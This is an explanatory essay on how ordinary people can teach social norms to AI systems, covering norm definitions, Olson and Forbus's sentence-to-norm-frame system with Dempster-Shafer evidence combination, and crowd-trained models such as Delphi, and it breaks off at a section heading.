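# Teaching Social Norms to AI Systems in Everyday Language: What Ordinary People Can and Cannot Convey

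## Social norms and the ways of teaching them to a machine

Teaching social norms to an AI system in everyday language means telling it, without programming, how members of a group expect one another to behave. The teacher may be a parent, a nurse, a shop manager or somebody typing to a chatbot. The learner may be a robot or a language model. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text and, with tools, to act.

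Suppose a robot in a care home's common room can operate the television. A resident tells it, "We take turns here. If you picked last night, somebody else picks tonight." She is a lay teacher, a person without AI expertise who tries to shape a system's behaviour. Her words are an instruction, a statement of what the group requires, allows or forbids. "Most evenings Frank picks" would be a report of practice, a statement of what people commonly do. If Frank takes the remote control two nights running and the others frown at him, the frown is a sanction, a visible negative response to a norm violation, which can be anything from a look to a penalty. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a care-home television as an example, but there a new employee or a robot has to work out the rules, without being told, from what people do and how they react.

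### What a social norm is

The rule about the television is a social norm, meaning a group's shared expectation about what one should, may or must not do in a given situation. Members usually back such expectations with approval and disapproval. Setman and Kelly (2020), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, list rules against theft and promise-breaking alongside rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation, and add that such rules can influence behaviour even when unwritten. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, count freedoms as norms too, such as "one is free to choose what books to read", along with prohibitions such as a ban on blasphemous books.

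"Norm" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An injunctive norm is about what people ought to do, or what others approve of. A descriptive norm is about what people commonly do, whether or not anyone approves of it. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, illustrate the difference with cheating, which is common although few people would call it permissible. "People often cheat" and "you should not cheat" can therefore both be correct.

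Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that the two kinds of norm influence people separately. To test this, they littered the floor of a hospital parking garage with handbills, wrappers and cups or cleaned it completely, then watched what 139 returning drivers did with a handbill left under the windscreen wiper. In the dirty garage 41% dropped it on the ground, against 11% in the clean one. The gap was wider when drivers had just seen an accomplice of the researchers throw down a handbill. In that case 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% when the accomplice only walked past. (The drop from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant alone, but the widening of the gap was.) Public disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout. The researchers had changed only the evidence of what other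 people did and how much attention the drivers paid to it.

A machine should store what people do separately from what they are supposed to do. If it treats "people drop litter here" and "do not drop litter here" as two answers to one question, it will discard one of them.

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as "an instruction to (not) perform action A in context C", provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it. The demand separates a norm from a widespread preference. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other, while putting milk in coffee is only a common preference. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might uphold a norm for years without having to punish anyone. Li and colleagues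 instead define a norm as a public sorting of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. The choice of definition matters because a machine that learns norms only from sanctions will miss any norm that everyone already follows.

Olson and Forbus separate the two conditions that Malle and colleagues combine in their definition of a norm, compliance and demand. If a norm strictly requires both, "do not cheat" stops being a norm in a school where most pupils cheat, even if every pupil still condemns cheating. Olson and Forbus think this assumes too good a world. Their system stores how people judge a behaviour and how often they do it as separate entries in a "norm frame", and the entries may disagree. This suits a system that learns from speech, because people make both kinds of statement. One could check "people never eat on the bus" by riding the bus and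 counting, but no count would show whether "you should not eat on the bus" is right. The two positions are closer than their definitions suggest, since Malle and colleagues also want a machine to estimate compliance and demand separately, and they note that strong demand sometimes persists after compliance has begun to fall.

Norms also differ in where they get their authority. A convention holds only because a group follows it, and the group could change it. The care home could switch from taking turns to drawing lots, and drawing lots would then be the norm. A moral norm applies regardless of what a group or an authority says. If the residents voted to let the robot hit anyone who hogged the remote control, hitting them would still be wrong. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, similarly defines morality as objective norms that may conflict with a society's own and may not exist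 in the minds of any population. If he is right, even extensive questioning and observation of people might not reveal these norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, philosophers also distinguish social norms, conventions and descriptive norms by the expectations that support each. Researchers dispute how sharply ordinary people separate the moral from the conventional. A machine cannot tell the two apart by how strongly people react to violations because, as Wynn and colleagues point out, groups enforce dress codes and greeting rituals in earnest even when these have no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

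### What a machine needs in order to hold a norm

Malle and colleagues derive six requirements from the way people seem to carry norms in their heads.

A machine has to distinguish between prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions because each affects planning differently. A prescription sets a goal, a prohibition stops one, and a permission lets an existing goal stand. The machine also has to recognise which context it is in. In one study, people were asked what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they gave applied to only one scene, so a rule stated without its setting will usually mislead.

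The machine also needs each norm's prevalence, which is the share of the community that complies, and its demand, which is how strongly people insist on it. English has phrases for fine degrees of demand, with "frowned upon" weaker than "forbidden", and participants in the group's preliminary studies largely agreed on how to order such phrases. The fifth requirement is resolving conflicts. When every available action breaks some norm, the machine should use these strengths to choose the least serious violation. The sixth is organisation. Malle and colleagues suggest a network with widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge, in which norms that belong to the same setting activate each other.

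They also sketch a notation in which 𝔻(A, C) is the status of action A in context C, with a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. A proposal they cite represents prevalence as a confidence interval around that value. For example, "Let somebody else choose tonight", in the common room, might have a value of 0.9 with a narrow interval if nearly all the residents go along with it. But everyone may be certain that cheating is wrong even though many of them cheat, and a wide interval would wrongly represent that as doubt about whether it is wrong.

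All of this is a specification drawn from psychology, and Malle and colleagues did not build the machine it describes. The norms came from research participants responding to scenes, and no system learned from what they wrote.

### Four ways of teaching

Instruction is the most direct way to teach a machine a norm. *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, the slides that accompany Olson and Forbus's paper, gives the pattern as "You should do X". The choice of verb can show how strong the norm is, and an instruction sometimes also conveys how widely people follow it, as in "everybody here is making a donation". But according to Malle and colleagues, instructions always leave the context and the action underspecified. For example, "We take turns" does not settle whether a visiting grandson gets a turn, or whether the ten-minute news bulletin counts as one. People also rarely state norms explicitly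 in ordinary life, so a machine that learns only from overheard speech will encounter few such statements unless someone sets out to teach it. Olson and Forbus present their system as a foundation for everyday people to train AI, but instead of testing it with such people, they used 100 norm-stating sentences that they had written themselves or simplified from etiquette books and web posts.

Demonstration needs no words, since the robot can watch the residents pass the remote control around. This works much better for prescriptions than for prohibitions, because somebody who obeys a prohibition typically does nothing that an observer could see. An observer can also confuse norms with wants. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people at the beach eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing reflects a norm. Two hints are that each person gives something up to queue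 and that everyone queues in much the same way. But to use the first hint, a machine has to work out what the people would rather be doing.

With evaluative feedback the order is reversed. The system acts, and a person then praises, blames or rates what it did. The message is about the system's own conduct, which makes it easier to apply, but the system must risk a mistake to get it. Malle and colleagues did not want robots to find out by trial and error, among real people, what they may do. Praise is scarce in daily life besides, since nobody gets congratulated for standing in line. (A developer who pays people to rate answers gets round the scarcity, at the price of taking the judgments out of the setting where the norm lives.)

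The learner can also watch others being sanctioned, as when the robot sees people frown at Frank. A frown shows that people demand the behavior, which demonstration alone does not. People can also describe such disapproval in words, as in Olson and Forbus's example, "Nia's mother was upset with her for doing X." But someone has to break the norm first, so disapproval is less frequent in the societies that comply most, where one would most like a machine to learn. Sanctions also often fail to identify the rule that was broken. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and exclusion among the usual ones, and all three have this problem.

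Malle and colleagues concluded that observation alone would not produce a norm-competent machine. They recommended a hybrid approach, in which designers give the machine a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the machine adds to and revises that set by all these methods. They based this 2019 recommendation on their analysis of the evidence and did not test it in an experiment. Language models now acquire many familiar norms from their training text, whether or not anyone chose them. Wynn and colleagues and Li and colleagues therefore both test their systems on invented norms, which no model could have read about beforehand.

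### Where lay language enters a system

Telling a system a norm while using it has the most limited effect of any way of teaching it. When the resident speaks to a robot that runs on a language model, her sentence becomes part of the prompt, the text that steers the model without changing its parameters (the numbers set by training). Her rule lasts as long as the conversation. If the product has a stored memory, it can save the rule and add it to later prompts, so the rule may last until somebody deletes it. Either way, the rule applies only to that robot or account, and a robot in the next care home behaves as before.

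Judgments and ratings influence a model less directly. A developer shows people descriptions of conduct, or pairs of answers from a model, and asks how acceptable they are or which is better. The developer then uses the replies for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate model to predict the ratings and then trains the language model to score well by those predictions. The changes affect everyone who uses the finished model and last until the developer retrains or replaces it. A single rater has little influence and no practical way to withdraw a judgment.

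Members of the public can also write or vote on principles for a developer to use in training. The developer could use these in Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and compares answers according to written principles. The training again affects every user. Unlike ratings, the principles remain readable, so people can dispute one and ask for another. Amending the list does not change the model until the developer retrains it or puts the new text into its prompt.

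Wynn and colleagues object that reinforcement learning from human feedback, Constitutional AI and similar methods align a model to individuals, or to aggregates of individuals, and so miss group dynamics. The objection has some force against ratings, because a thousand private opinions about television do not establish what the arrangement is in one common room. It has less force against the resident's account, because she was reporting what her group expects rather than what she wants.

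### Four views of what lay teaching can do

Olson and Forbus come closest to the view that a machine can learn most norms by being told them, if it can turn plain sentences into records and weigh conflicting records against each other. Other researchers want a model to learn from the judgments of very many people, so that its behaviour doesn't depend on one teacher's mistakes or oddities. Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues want machines to have normative competence, the ability to infer from behaviour and sanctions what a community expects and to act on it. Their reason is that groups leave many norms unstated and change them faster than training can keep up. In later work, Olson argues that a machine can adopt norms from other people more safely when it has its own moral reasoner. The strong form of this view is that lay teaching is safe only when backed by fixed moral principles.

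## The view that ordinary people can teach norms by stating them

Colleagues tell a new nurse many of a ward's norms. The case for teaching machines by instruction starts from the fact that people already teach each other this way. In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz discusses machines that learn a task by interacting with a person who does no programming. He calls spoken or written instruction "an intuitive modality for humans", who are "used to teaching each other through natural language dialogues", and he expects it to take less training and preparation than programming.

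Telling a machine a norm is also faster than having it learn from data, because the machine would have to build a general description of the task from many small observations, while an instructor can state that description directly. Being told "No vacuuming during visiting hours" could spare a cleaning robot many trials. The machine can also ask the instructor when it is stuck. A machine that learns only from data has nobody to ask, and if the answer is not in the data, Scheutz writes, "no statistical process in the world will be able to extract it".

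The teacher can find out immediately whether the machine has understood the lesson. Scheutz leaves open how. The machine might demonstrate what it has learned or repeat the lesson in its own words. For a prohibition, repeating is the better check, since a robot that isn't vacuuming may just be idle.

Researchers in machine ethics usually write norms by hand in a formal language. Olson thinks this makes the result expensive and biased because it takes technical expertise. Someone who knows how things are done in the common room can rarely write formal logic, but with plain speech she could add a norm herself, and add exceptions as they come up.

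None of these arguments shows that stating norms is enough to teach most of them, and neither Scheutz nor Olson claims that it is. But in November 2021, Olson and Forbus published a system that learns norms only from plain sentences. Every step in the system is explicit, so we can see what information it gets from a sentence and what is lost.

### From a sentence to a record

The system runs inside Companion, a research architecture that reasons with explicit facts and rules. When somebody types "Do not eat on the bus", a parser works out the grammar and replaces the words with concepts from NextKB, a large knowledge base of everyday actions and places. "Eat" becomes EatingEvent and "bus" becomes Bus-RoadVehicle. Many words could stand for several concepts, and the parser keeps all the candidates at first. For example, "run" in "You can run in the park" might mean to jog or to flow.

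Hand-written rules then check whether the sentence introduces a norm. Olson and Forbus took the idea from the study of narrative. A listener who hears "you should" expects the speaker to name a behaviour next, which helps her interpret what follows. The rules search the parsed sentence for an evaluation ("you should") or a frequency ("people often"), for a behaviour, and for a place. Since the behaviour must be a human action or state, the rules discard the reading of "run" that involves water. In the bus sentence, the negation around the action marks a prohibition.

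If the search succeeds, the system builds a norm frame, a record with slots for the behaviour, context, evaluation and prevalence. The evaluation can be "required", "optional" or "forbidden", and the prevalence can be "continuously", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". A frame must include a behaviour and at least one of evaluation and prevalence. The context may be empty because speakers often leave it out, in which case the system files the norm under places in general.

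Most frames are only candidates for norms. Olson and Forbus count a frame as an injunctive norm if its evaluation is required or forbidden, and as a descriptive norm if its prevalence is "often" or "continuously". "You may eat on the bus" and "People rarely eat on the bus" both fill frames, but neither is a norm by these definitions, although a newcomer might learn a good deal from the second.

Finally, the system looks for an existing frame with the same behaviour and context. If it finds one, it adds the new sentence to that frame as evidence and records who said it. Otherwise, it stores the new frame. It never overwrites earlier entries, so the same record can hold both the driver's view and a passenger's contrary view.

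### What the verb carries and what it loses

The evaluation depends almost entirely on one small table. It maps "ought to", "should", "must" and bare commands such as "Sit in church" to required, "can" and "may" to optional, and "should not", "must not", "cannot" and "do not" to forbidden.

The entry for "can" needs justification. In deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, whatever is required is also permitted, so a permission leaves open whether the act is a duty. Olson and Forbus argue that an instructor who says "You can eat on the bus" also implies that eating is not required. They follow the philosopher Paul Grice in assuming that speakers are as specific as they can be, so an instructor who thought eating was required would have said so. A listener who asks "Can I eat here?", however, only wants to know whether eating is forbidden, not whether it is required.

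Merging "should" with "must" is a more serious problem. The system records both "You should bring a bottle to dinner" and "You must wear a seat belt" as "required". If the two ever conflict, it cannot do what Malle and colleagues wanted, which is to choose the less serious violation. Extra evidence doesn't help, because ten people saying "you should bring a bottle" make the system surer that bringing one is required, but not that the requirement is mild.

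The frame has no slot for a reason or a penalty either. If a passenger says "Do not eat on the bus, because the driver has a nut allergy", a human listener can infer that an apple is probably fine and that the rule may lapse when another driver takes over. At best, the system would keep the prohibition and lose the reason. It would also lose a penalty such as "or you'll get a fine", from which it could have learned how seriously the bus company takes the matter.

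The verbs are also ambiguous. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that people use "must" both for what a norm requires and for what is necessary to reach a goal. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who observed that poison may be a necessary means to a killing without anybody having a duty to give it. If the table is the only guide, "You must press the button to get off" looks like a social obligation to press buttons. Similarly, "can" may express either ability or permission.

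### Weighing what different people say

People disagree about norms, so the system needs a way to combine their statements. Olson and Forbus use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a source commit part of its weight, or "mass", to an answer and leave the rest uncommitted. They saw two advantages over ordinary Bayesian probability. The theory needs no prior probabilities, and nobody knows where to get one for a claim such as "eating on a bus is forbidden". It can also assign weight to a group of answers without dividing it between them. In their example, a child on a first visit to a steakhouse sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and notices that nobody objects. The silence counts against "forbidden" but doesn't help the child decide between "optional" and "required".

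Explicit sentences lack that sort of ambiguity, so each one puts a mass of 0.9 on a single evaluation. The remaining 0.1 goes to "unknown", meaning any of the three, because trust in a speaker is never complete. The system then computes an interval for each evaluation. The lower end, called belief, is the mass that directly supports the evaluation. The upper end, called plausibility, is all the mass that does not contradict it. After one person has said "You may eat on the bus", the interval for "optional" runs from 0.9 to 1, and the intervals for the other two run from 0 to 0.1.

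Dempster's rule combines two sources, with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, as follows:

$$m_{12}(c) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{a \cap b = c} m_1(a)\,m_2(b), \qquad K = \sum_{a \cap b = \emptyset} m_1(a)\,m_2(b)$$

The rule multiplies every mass from the first source by every mass from the second. If the two answers are compatible, the product goes to what they have in common. If they contradict each other, the product goes into $K$, which the rule discards before scaling up the remaining masses to total 1. Suppose one speaker calls eating optional and another calls it forbidden, each with a mass of 0.9. The contradiction takes up 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the total, which leaves 0.09 for optional, 0.09 for forbidden and 0.01 for unknown. After scaling, these become 0.474, 0.474 and 0.053.

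When every statement has the same 0.9 and 0.1, the masses can be found with a shortcut that follows from the rule, though Olson and Forbus do not print it. An evaluation backed by $n$ statements gets $10^n - 1$ points, "unknown" gets one point, and each one's mass is its points divided by the total. Two statements are worth 99 points and three are worth 999.

In Olson and Forbus's main example, five sources talk about eating on the bus. Olson and Forbus report the final intervals and graph how permissible eating seems as the statements come in. The table below applies the shortcut after each statement.

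| New statement | Required | Optional | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver: "You may eat on the bus." | 0–0.1 | 0.9–1 | 0–0.1 |
| Close friend: "You should not eat on the bus." | 0–0.053 | 0.474–0.526 | 0.474–0.526 |
| Another friend: "Do not eat on the bus." | 0–0.009 | 0.083–0.092 | 0.908–0.917 |
| Stranger: "You should eat on the bus." | 0.076–0.085 | 0.076–0.085 | 0.839–0.847 |
| Sign: "You can eat on the bus." | 0.043–0.048 | 0.476–0.481 | 0.476–0.481 |

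(The last row agrees with the published figures except in one place. Olson and Forbus give 0.043 as the upper end for required, but by their own rule it is the lower end.)

The intervals distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Before anyone has spoken, each evaluation could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After five statements, the intervals are less than 0.005 wide and the two leading ones are just under 0.5, so the system has plenty of evidence, but that evidence is split. A single probability of 0.48 would not have shown whether people disagreed or the system lacked evidence.

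To answer a question or act, though, the system needs a verdict. It treats an evaluation as believed when the midpoint between belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. In the bus example, its verdict changes several times. It first believes the driver's statement that eating is optional, with a midpoint of 0.95, but stops believing it when the first friend disagrees. The second friend's statement raises the midpoint for forbidden to 0.913, so the system believes that eating is forbidden. Then the stranger says that one *should* eat on the bus, which nobody else says, and the midpoint for forbidden falls to 0.843. The system no longer believes any single evaluation, and the sign doesn't change that. It can still conclude that eating is not required, because the midpoint for optional and forbidden taken together is about 0.92 after the stranger speaks and 0.95 after the sign.

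The paper does not mention some consequences of these defaults, but they follow from the same arithmetic. The first statement on any subject is always believed, even if it comes from a passing stranger, because one uncontradicted statement has a midpoint of 0.95. Two contradictory statements cancel out at 0.5. If speakers divide between two evaluations, only the size of the lead matters, so a majority of one is enough to restore belief however many people have spoken. Two against one gives 0.913, and 51 against 50 gives 0.909. But if 50 of 101 bus passengers think eating on the bus is fine, the passengers disagree and have no settled norm.

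That result also depends on the exact threshold. As the number of speakers grows, the midpoint for a majority of one approaches 10/11, or about 0.909, just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.92, a majority of one would never be enough if anyone disagreed, although the system would still accept an uncontested statement from a single stranger.

The system also gives all five sources equal weight. Most people would give more weight to the driver and the sign, which presumably represent the bus company, and conclude that eating is allowed. The system does record where each sentence came from, and Olson and Forbus mention that a later version could let one kind of evidence outrank another. The 2021 version also treats each sentence as new evidence, so if a friend repeats a statement, it counts twice.

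### A theory of whom to trust

In *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, Olson and Forbus (2024) return to the fixed 0.9 and try to justify a different number for each speaker. They imagine visiting an island inhabited by people called the Flarps. Mary, who has just moved there, whispers in the library that "you don't have to wear shoes in public". Later, after his boss scolds him, a barista named Demarcus shouts at a customer to put shoes on. A sensible visitor discounts what Demarcus says because he was under pressure.

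They suggest that the visitor estimate how often she would say what she really thought in the speaker's position, and use that as the speaker's reliability. Mary gets 0.9 and Demarcus 0.3. Dempster's rule then gives "shoes are not required" a belief of 0.863 and a plausibility of 0.959, and the midpoint of 0.911 just reaches the threshold. If Demarcus had also been given 0.9, their opposing statements would have had equal support.

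One could instead test Mary's reliability by watching whether she criticises people for wearing shoes. Olson and Forbus reject this because they want the machine to learn what people believe, and somebody may think an act wrong without ever scolding anyone for it. Their own proposal has what they call a "cold start problem", because a machine that has never had a boss cannot work out what it would say in front of one.

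The rest of the theory sets conditions for any method of combining statements. Agreement should strengthen a conclusion and disagreement should weaken it. Neither the order of the statements nor the way the learner groups them should change the result, and reconsidering the same statement should add nothing. No speaker's opinion should disappear completely. Dempster's rule alone fails this last condition, because a source with a mass of 1 reduces belief in every opposing view to zero. Olson and Forbus fix this by always leaving some doubt, 0.1 by default, about what any speaker says. This gives minorities little protection. When three speakers disagree with one, the lone speaker's view keeps a belief of about 0.009, which is too small to affect the verdict.

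They also prove that the system cannot believe two incompatible evaluations at once if the threshold is above 0.5. If "required" and "forbidden" exclude each other, any mass that supports one counts against the other, so the belief in either plus the plausibility of the other is at most 1. The two midpoints therefore add up to at most 1, and both cannot be above one half. They further show that computing time grows only in proportion to the number of statements.

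These guarantees keep a machine from concluding that shoes are both compulsory and forbidden, but they do not ensure that it has understood the Flarps. The theory treats whatever a member of a group believes as a belief of the group, so Mary, a recent arrival, can alone speak for all Flarps until someone contradicts her. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* acknowledges that this groups silent members with talkative ones, that one person could still flood the system with statements, and that the threshold of 0.9 is arbitrary. The theory also describes what people think is right, whether or not they are correct, and Olson and Forbus warn against letting it guide a machine's conduct without separate moral guardrails.

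### When a teacher changes her mind

A single teacher may contradict herself because she is making an exception or has changed her mind. Olson gives the example of Karli, who said "Do not help me cook" some weeks ago and now says "Help me cook these vegetables." Counting votes makes no sense here, because both statements are Karli's. His 2025 dissertation handles such cases with a separate set of rules based on which statement is newer and which is more specific.

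A newer, narrower permission makes an exception to an older prohibition. If the machine has been told not to help and is later told it may help with the vegetables, it may help with those and nothing else. A newer, broader prohibition cancels an older permission. If Karli has said both "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", the narrower prohibition holds whichever she said first. These rules match how people commonly give instructions, stating a broad rule and then its exceptions. They also let a lay teacher correct the machine without finding and deleting an old entry.

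For a group, however, the 2024 theory requires that the order of statements make no difference, and Olson admits that he does not yet know how to combine the two approaches. This is a problem because groups also change their minds. Suppose that ten care-home residents have each told a robot "You must take turns with the television." They then meet, decide to relax the rule, and each tell the robot "You can take turns." By the arithmetic above, ten old statements against ten new ones leave the robot evenly split between "required" and "optional". It would believe that taking turns is permissible, but not that it has become optional, even though the residents all agree that it has. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* suggests counting only each person's latest statement, but leaves this to future work.

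### What the tests measured

Olson and Forbus tested the 2021 system on 235 sentences. Of these, 100 stated norms, half as instructions and half as reports of practice, and 135 did not. Some of the 135 came from simplified encyclopedia articles on subjects such as Immanuel Kant and mathematics. Others were designed to mislead the system, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which mentions the same behaviour and place as "You should not yell in the library." The system built a frame for all 100 norms (recall 1.0) and wrongly built one for 4 of the other 135 sentences (precision 0.96).

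They then asked the system about what it had learned, with questions such as "How often is someone singing at a recital?" It answered all 47 correctly for injunctive norms and all 47 for descriptive ones. They accepted a broader answer where the training sentences conflicted. For example, the set included both "You can eat in the kitchen" and "You should eat in the kitchen", so the expected reply was that eating there is permissible. Dempster-Shafer theory handles this case well, because "optional or required" can have a midpoint of 0.974 even though neither "optional" nor "required" is believed separately.

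The perfect scores show only that the system accurately recorded the norms it was given. Each question asked, in one of two fixed wordings, for a norm that the sentences had just stated, and none required the system to apply a norm to a new situation. The sentences, which Olson and Forbus had written or simplified themselves, were also unusually tidy, and together they covered every pattern the rules could detect. The scores therefore do not show how the system would handle a looser statement such as "we don't really do that here".

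In his dissertation, Olson repeated the language test on 105 sentences, using a revised system of about fifty rules. The system recognised 48 of 50 instructions; one of the two it missed was "You can play songs at concerts". It correctly ignored 53 of the 55 other sentences; one of the two it mistook for norms was "Jack was reading on the airplane". It interpreted all 48 recognised instructions correctly, but with manual help. NextKB distinguishes between eating and having a meal, and the rules could not determine which a speaker meant by "eat", so Olson assigned scores to the concepts by hand to decide such cases. Without the scores, the system recognised all 50 instructions but interpreted some wrongly.

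Other gaps would immediately matter to a lay teacher. The revised rules do not account for whom a norm applies to, so "Karli should not eat in the library" would become a rule for everybody. In a care home, "Frank shouldn't have sugar" could lead the system to deny dessert to all the residents. The rules also cannot detect weaker verdicts, such as Mary's "you don't have to", even though the theory can represent them. And they detect norms only within single sentences, while people often spread a norm over several.

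Olson designed the revised frame so that a speaker could fill it in piece by piece, but his own example shows how easily this can go wrong. In it, Karli forbids cooking peppers with a plastic spatula and later adds that she is okay with it if her son is asleep. The frame printed in the dissertation keeps the verdict "forbidden" and adds "son asleep" as its condition. By Olson's definitions, this would forbid the spatula only when her son is asleep, which is when Karli allows it.

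The parsing is the most dated part of this work. A current language model can parse "no food on the bus, please" without hand-written rules, and Olson plans to use language models in the parsing. Better parsing would still leave the problem of how to weigh one person's sentence against another's.

No lay teacher took part in any of these tests. Besides the language test, the dissertation reports two evaluations. One used dialogues that Olson and a colleague constructed for a chatbot called SocialBot. The other used situations from psychology questionnaires, which Olson converted into norms partly by hand. He was also collecting real conversations with SocialBot but left their analysis for later. SocialBot's users belonged to a computer science department, so those conversations would provide little evidence about people without technical training.

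Scheutz gives reasons to expect that ordinary people would be harder to learn from than an etiquette book. He describes human instructors as "sloppy" because they use words loosely, leave gaps and refer to the wrong objects. A human learner usually corrects for this without noticing. If a machine speaks fluently or looks human, people are likely to assume it has background knowledge that it may lack, and so explain less. The machine can ask for clarification, which is one of the main advantages of teaching by talking, but people soon tire of a robot that keeps asking.

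When people leave something out, it is often the norm itself. Somebody who tells a robot to build a fence will not think to add that it must not take the wood from the neighbour's fence, and somebody who asks for a Thanksgiving turkey will assume that the cook starts with a dead one. Scheutz thinks it is unclear whether a mistake like this would be the fault of the teacher who didn't mention the norm or the learning algorithm that failed to infer it. He expects people to blame the machine at first, while the technology is still developing.

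## The view that a model should learn from very many people's judgments

Nobody could list in advance everything a fence-building robot must not do. One response is for researchers to collect judgments about a great many situations from thousands of people rather than a single teacher, so that one person will mention what another leaves out.

A crowd should also be more accurate than one teacher. Suppose people rate how acceptable an act is. Person $i$'s rating differs from the group's actual norm $\mu$ by a personal error $e_i$ and by a bias $b$ that everybody the researchers asked has in common. The average of $n$ ratings is then

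$$\bar{r} = \mu + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the personal errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so with a hundred people it is a tenth of its size with one. But $b$ stays the same however many people answer. For example, if everyone asked is American and the norm is Indian, asking more Americans does not reduce $b$.

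Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, add two reasons for learning from examples instead of rules. First, rules conflict in real situations. "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings" breaks the rule against lying but follows the rule against hurting people, and neither rule determines which should take priority. Second, whoever writes the rules has to decide which ones to consider, while learning from a large collection of other people's verdicts leaves researchers less room for their own values. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to put many moral cases to many people and look for the pattern in their answers.

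### From forum posts to a "moral textbook"

For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes and colleagues collected descriptions of everyday situations, largely from Reddit, a site of discussion forums. They had crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, write "rules of thumb" for these situations, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The same person could write conflicting rules.

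Lourie, Le Bras and Choi instead used verdicts that a community had already given. On the forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe something they have done and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (2020) contains 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 judgments. The average is about 19 judgments per story, but the median is only eight. Even if a community were evenly divided, eight readers picked at random would split six to two or more lopsidedly about 29% of the time. People post when they suspect they have broken a norm, so norms that nobody thinks of breaking presumably seldom come up.

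Emelin and colleagues built *Moral Stories* (2020) on Social Chemistry. Each story has seven sentences, which give a norm, a situation, a character's goal, one way to reach it that respects the norm and one that violates it, and the likely consequence of each.

Jiang and colleagues combined Social Chemistry and Moral Stories with two smaller collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million examples. They used it to fine-tune a language model with 11 billion parameters and called the result Delphi. Given "helping a friend", Delphi produces "it's good", and given "helping a friend spread fake news", it produces "it's bad". Jiang and colleagues call the system descriptive because it predicts what people judge to be right. (This is not the same as a descriptive norm, since most of the judgments concern what people ought to do.)

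The 1.7 million examples come from a smaller number of separate decisions by people. The team generated about 478,000 of the statements from rules of thumb, partly by reversing them. Delphi should reject "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", for instance. Most of the other examples combine the same actions with different situations and wordings. Social Chemistry accounts for about 1.5 million examples and Moral Stories, which builds on it, for another 144,000, so counting the sources would greatly overstate how independent they are.

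Lay people did the teaching here, unlike in Olson and Forbus's tests. The annotators were mostly educated, white and American in the original papers that report who they were. Researchers chose the situations and the form of the answers, and no crowdworker was teaching a machine how things are done in their own home or workplace.

### How accurate Delphi was

On examples held back from training, Delphi gave the right answer 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5% without them. In the main comparison, three crowdworkers decided by majority vote whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible. In their automatic scoring, Jiang and colleagues merged good acts with those they called discretionary, because the line between the two is often unclear. The automatic score therefore shows whether Delphi recognises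 a prohibition, but not whether it can distinguish what someone should do from what they are merely allowed to do.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on a thousandth of its examples, roughly 1,700, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. Either the underlying model already contained a good deal of information about everyday norms, or many of the examples repeat each other.

Delphi also handled some changes of context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind, and Delphi beat GPT-3 on them by 16.1 percentage points.

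According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the team acknowledged early on that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Visitors found stranger cases after the Allen Institute for AI put a demo online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but $15 billion wasteful, and that visitors could easily prod it into racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The site soon added a disclaimer.

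Jiang and colleagues tested for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. The overall rejection rate fell to 0.2% when "have the right" was changed to "should have the right". Some of the errors may therefore come from treating a statement about rights as a description of how the world treats poor people. Others look like the bias $b$ in the formula above. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India "normal", although people there consider it unclean, and more answers from the same American crowdworkers would have done little to correct that.

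The team then gathered about 200,000 more answers to questions that visitors had asked the demonstration, many of which concerned race, gender and other identities. Training on these cut the failures from 1.3% to 0.7%. A crowd can thus correct some of its own errors if somebody knows which questions to ask it.

### When a few words change

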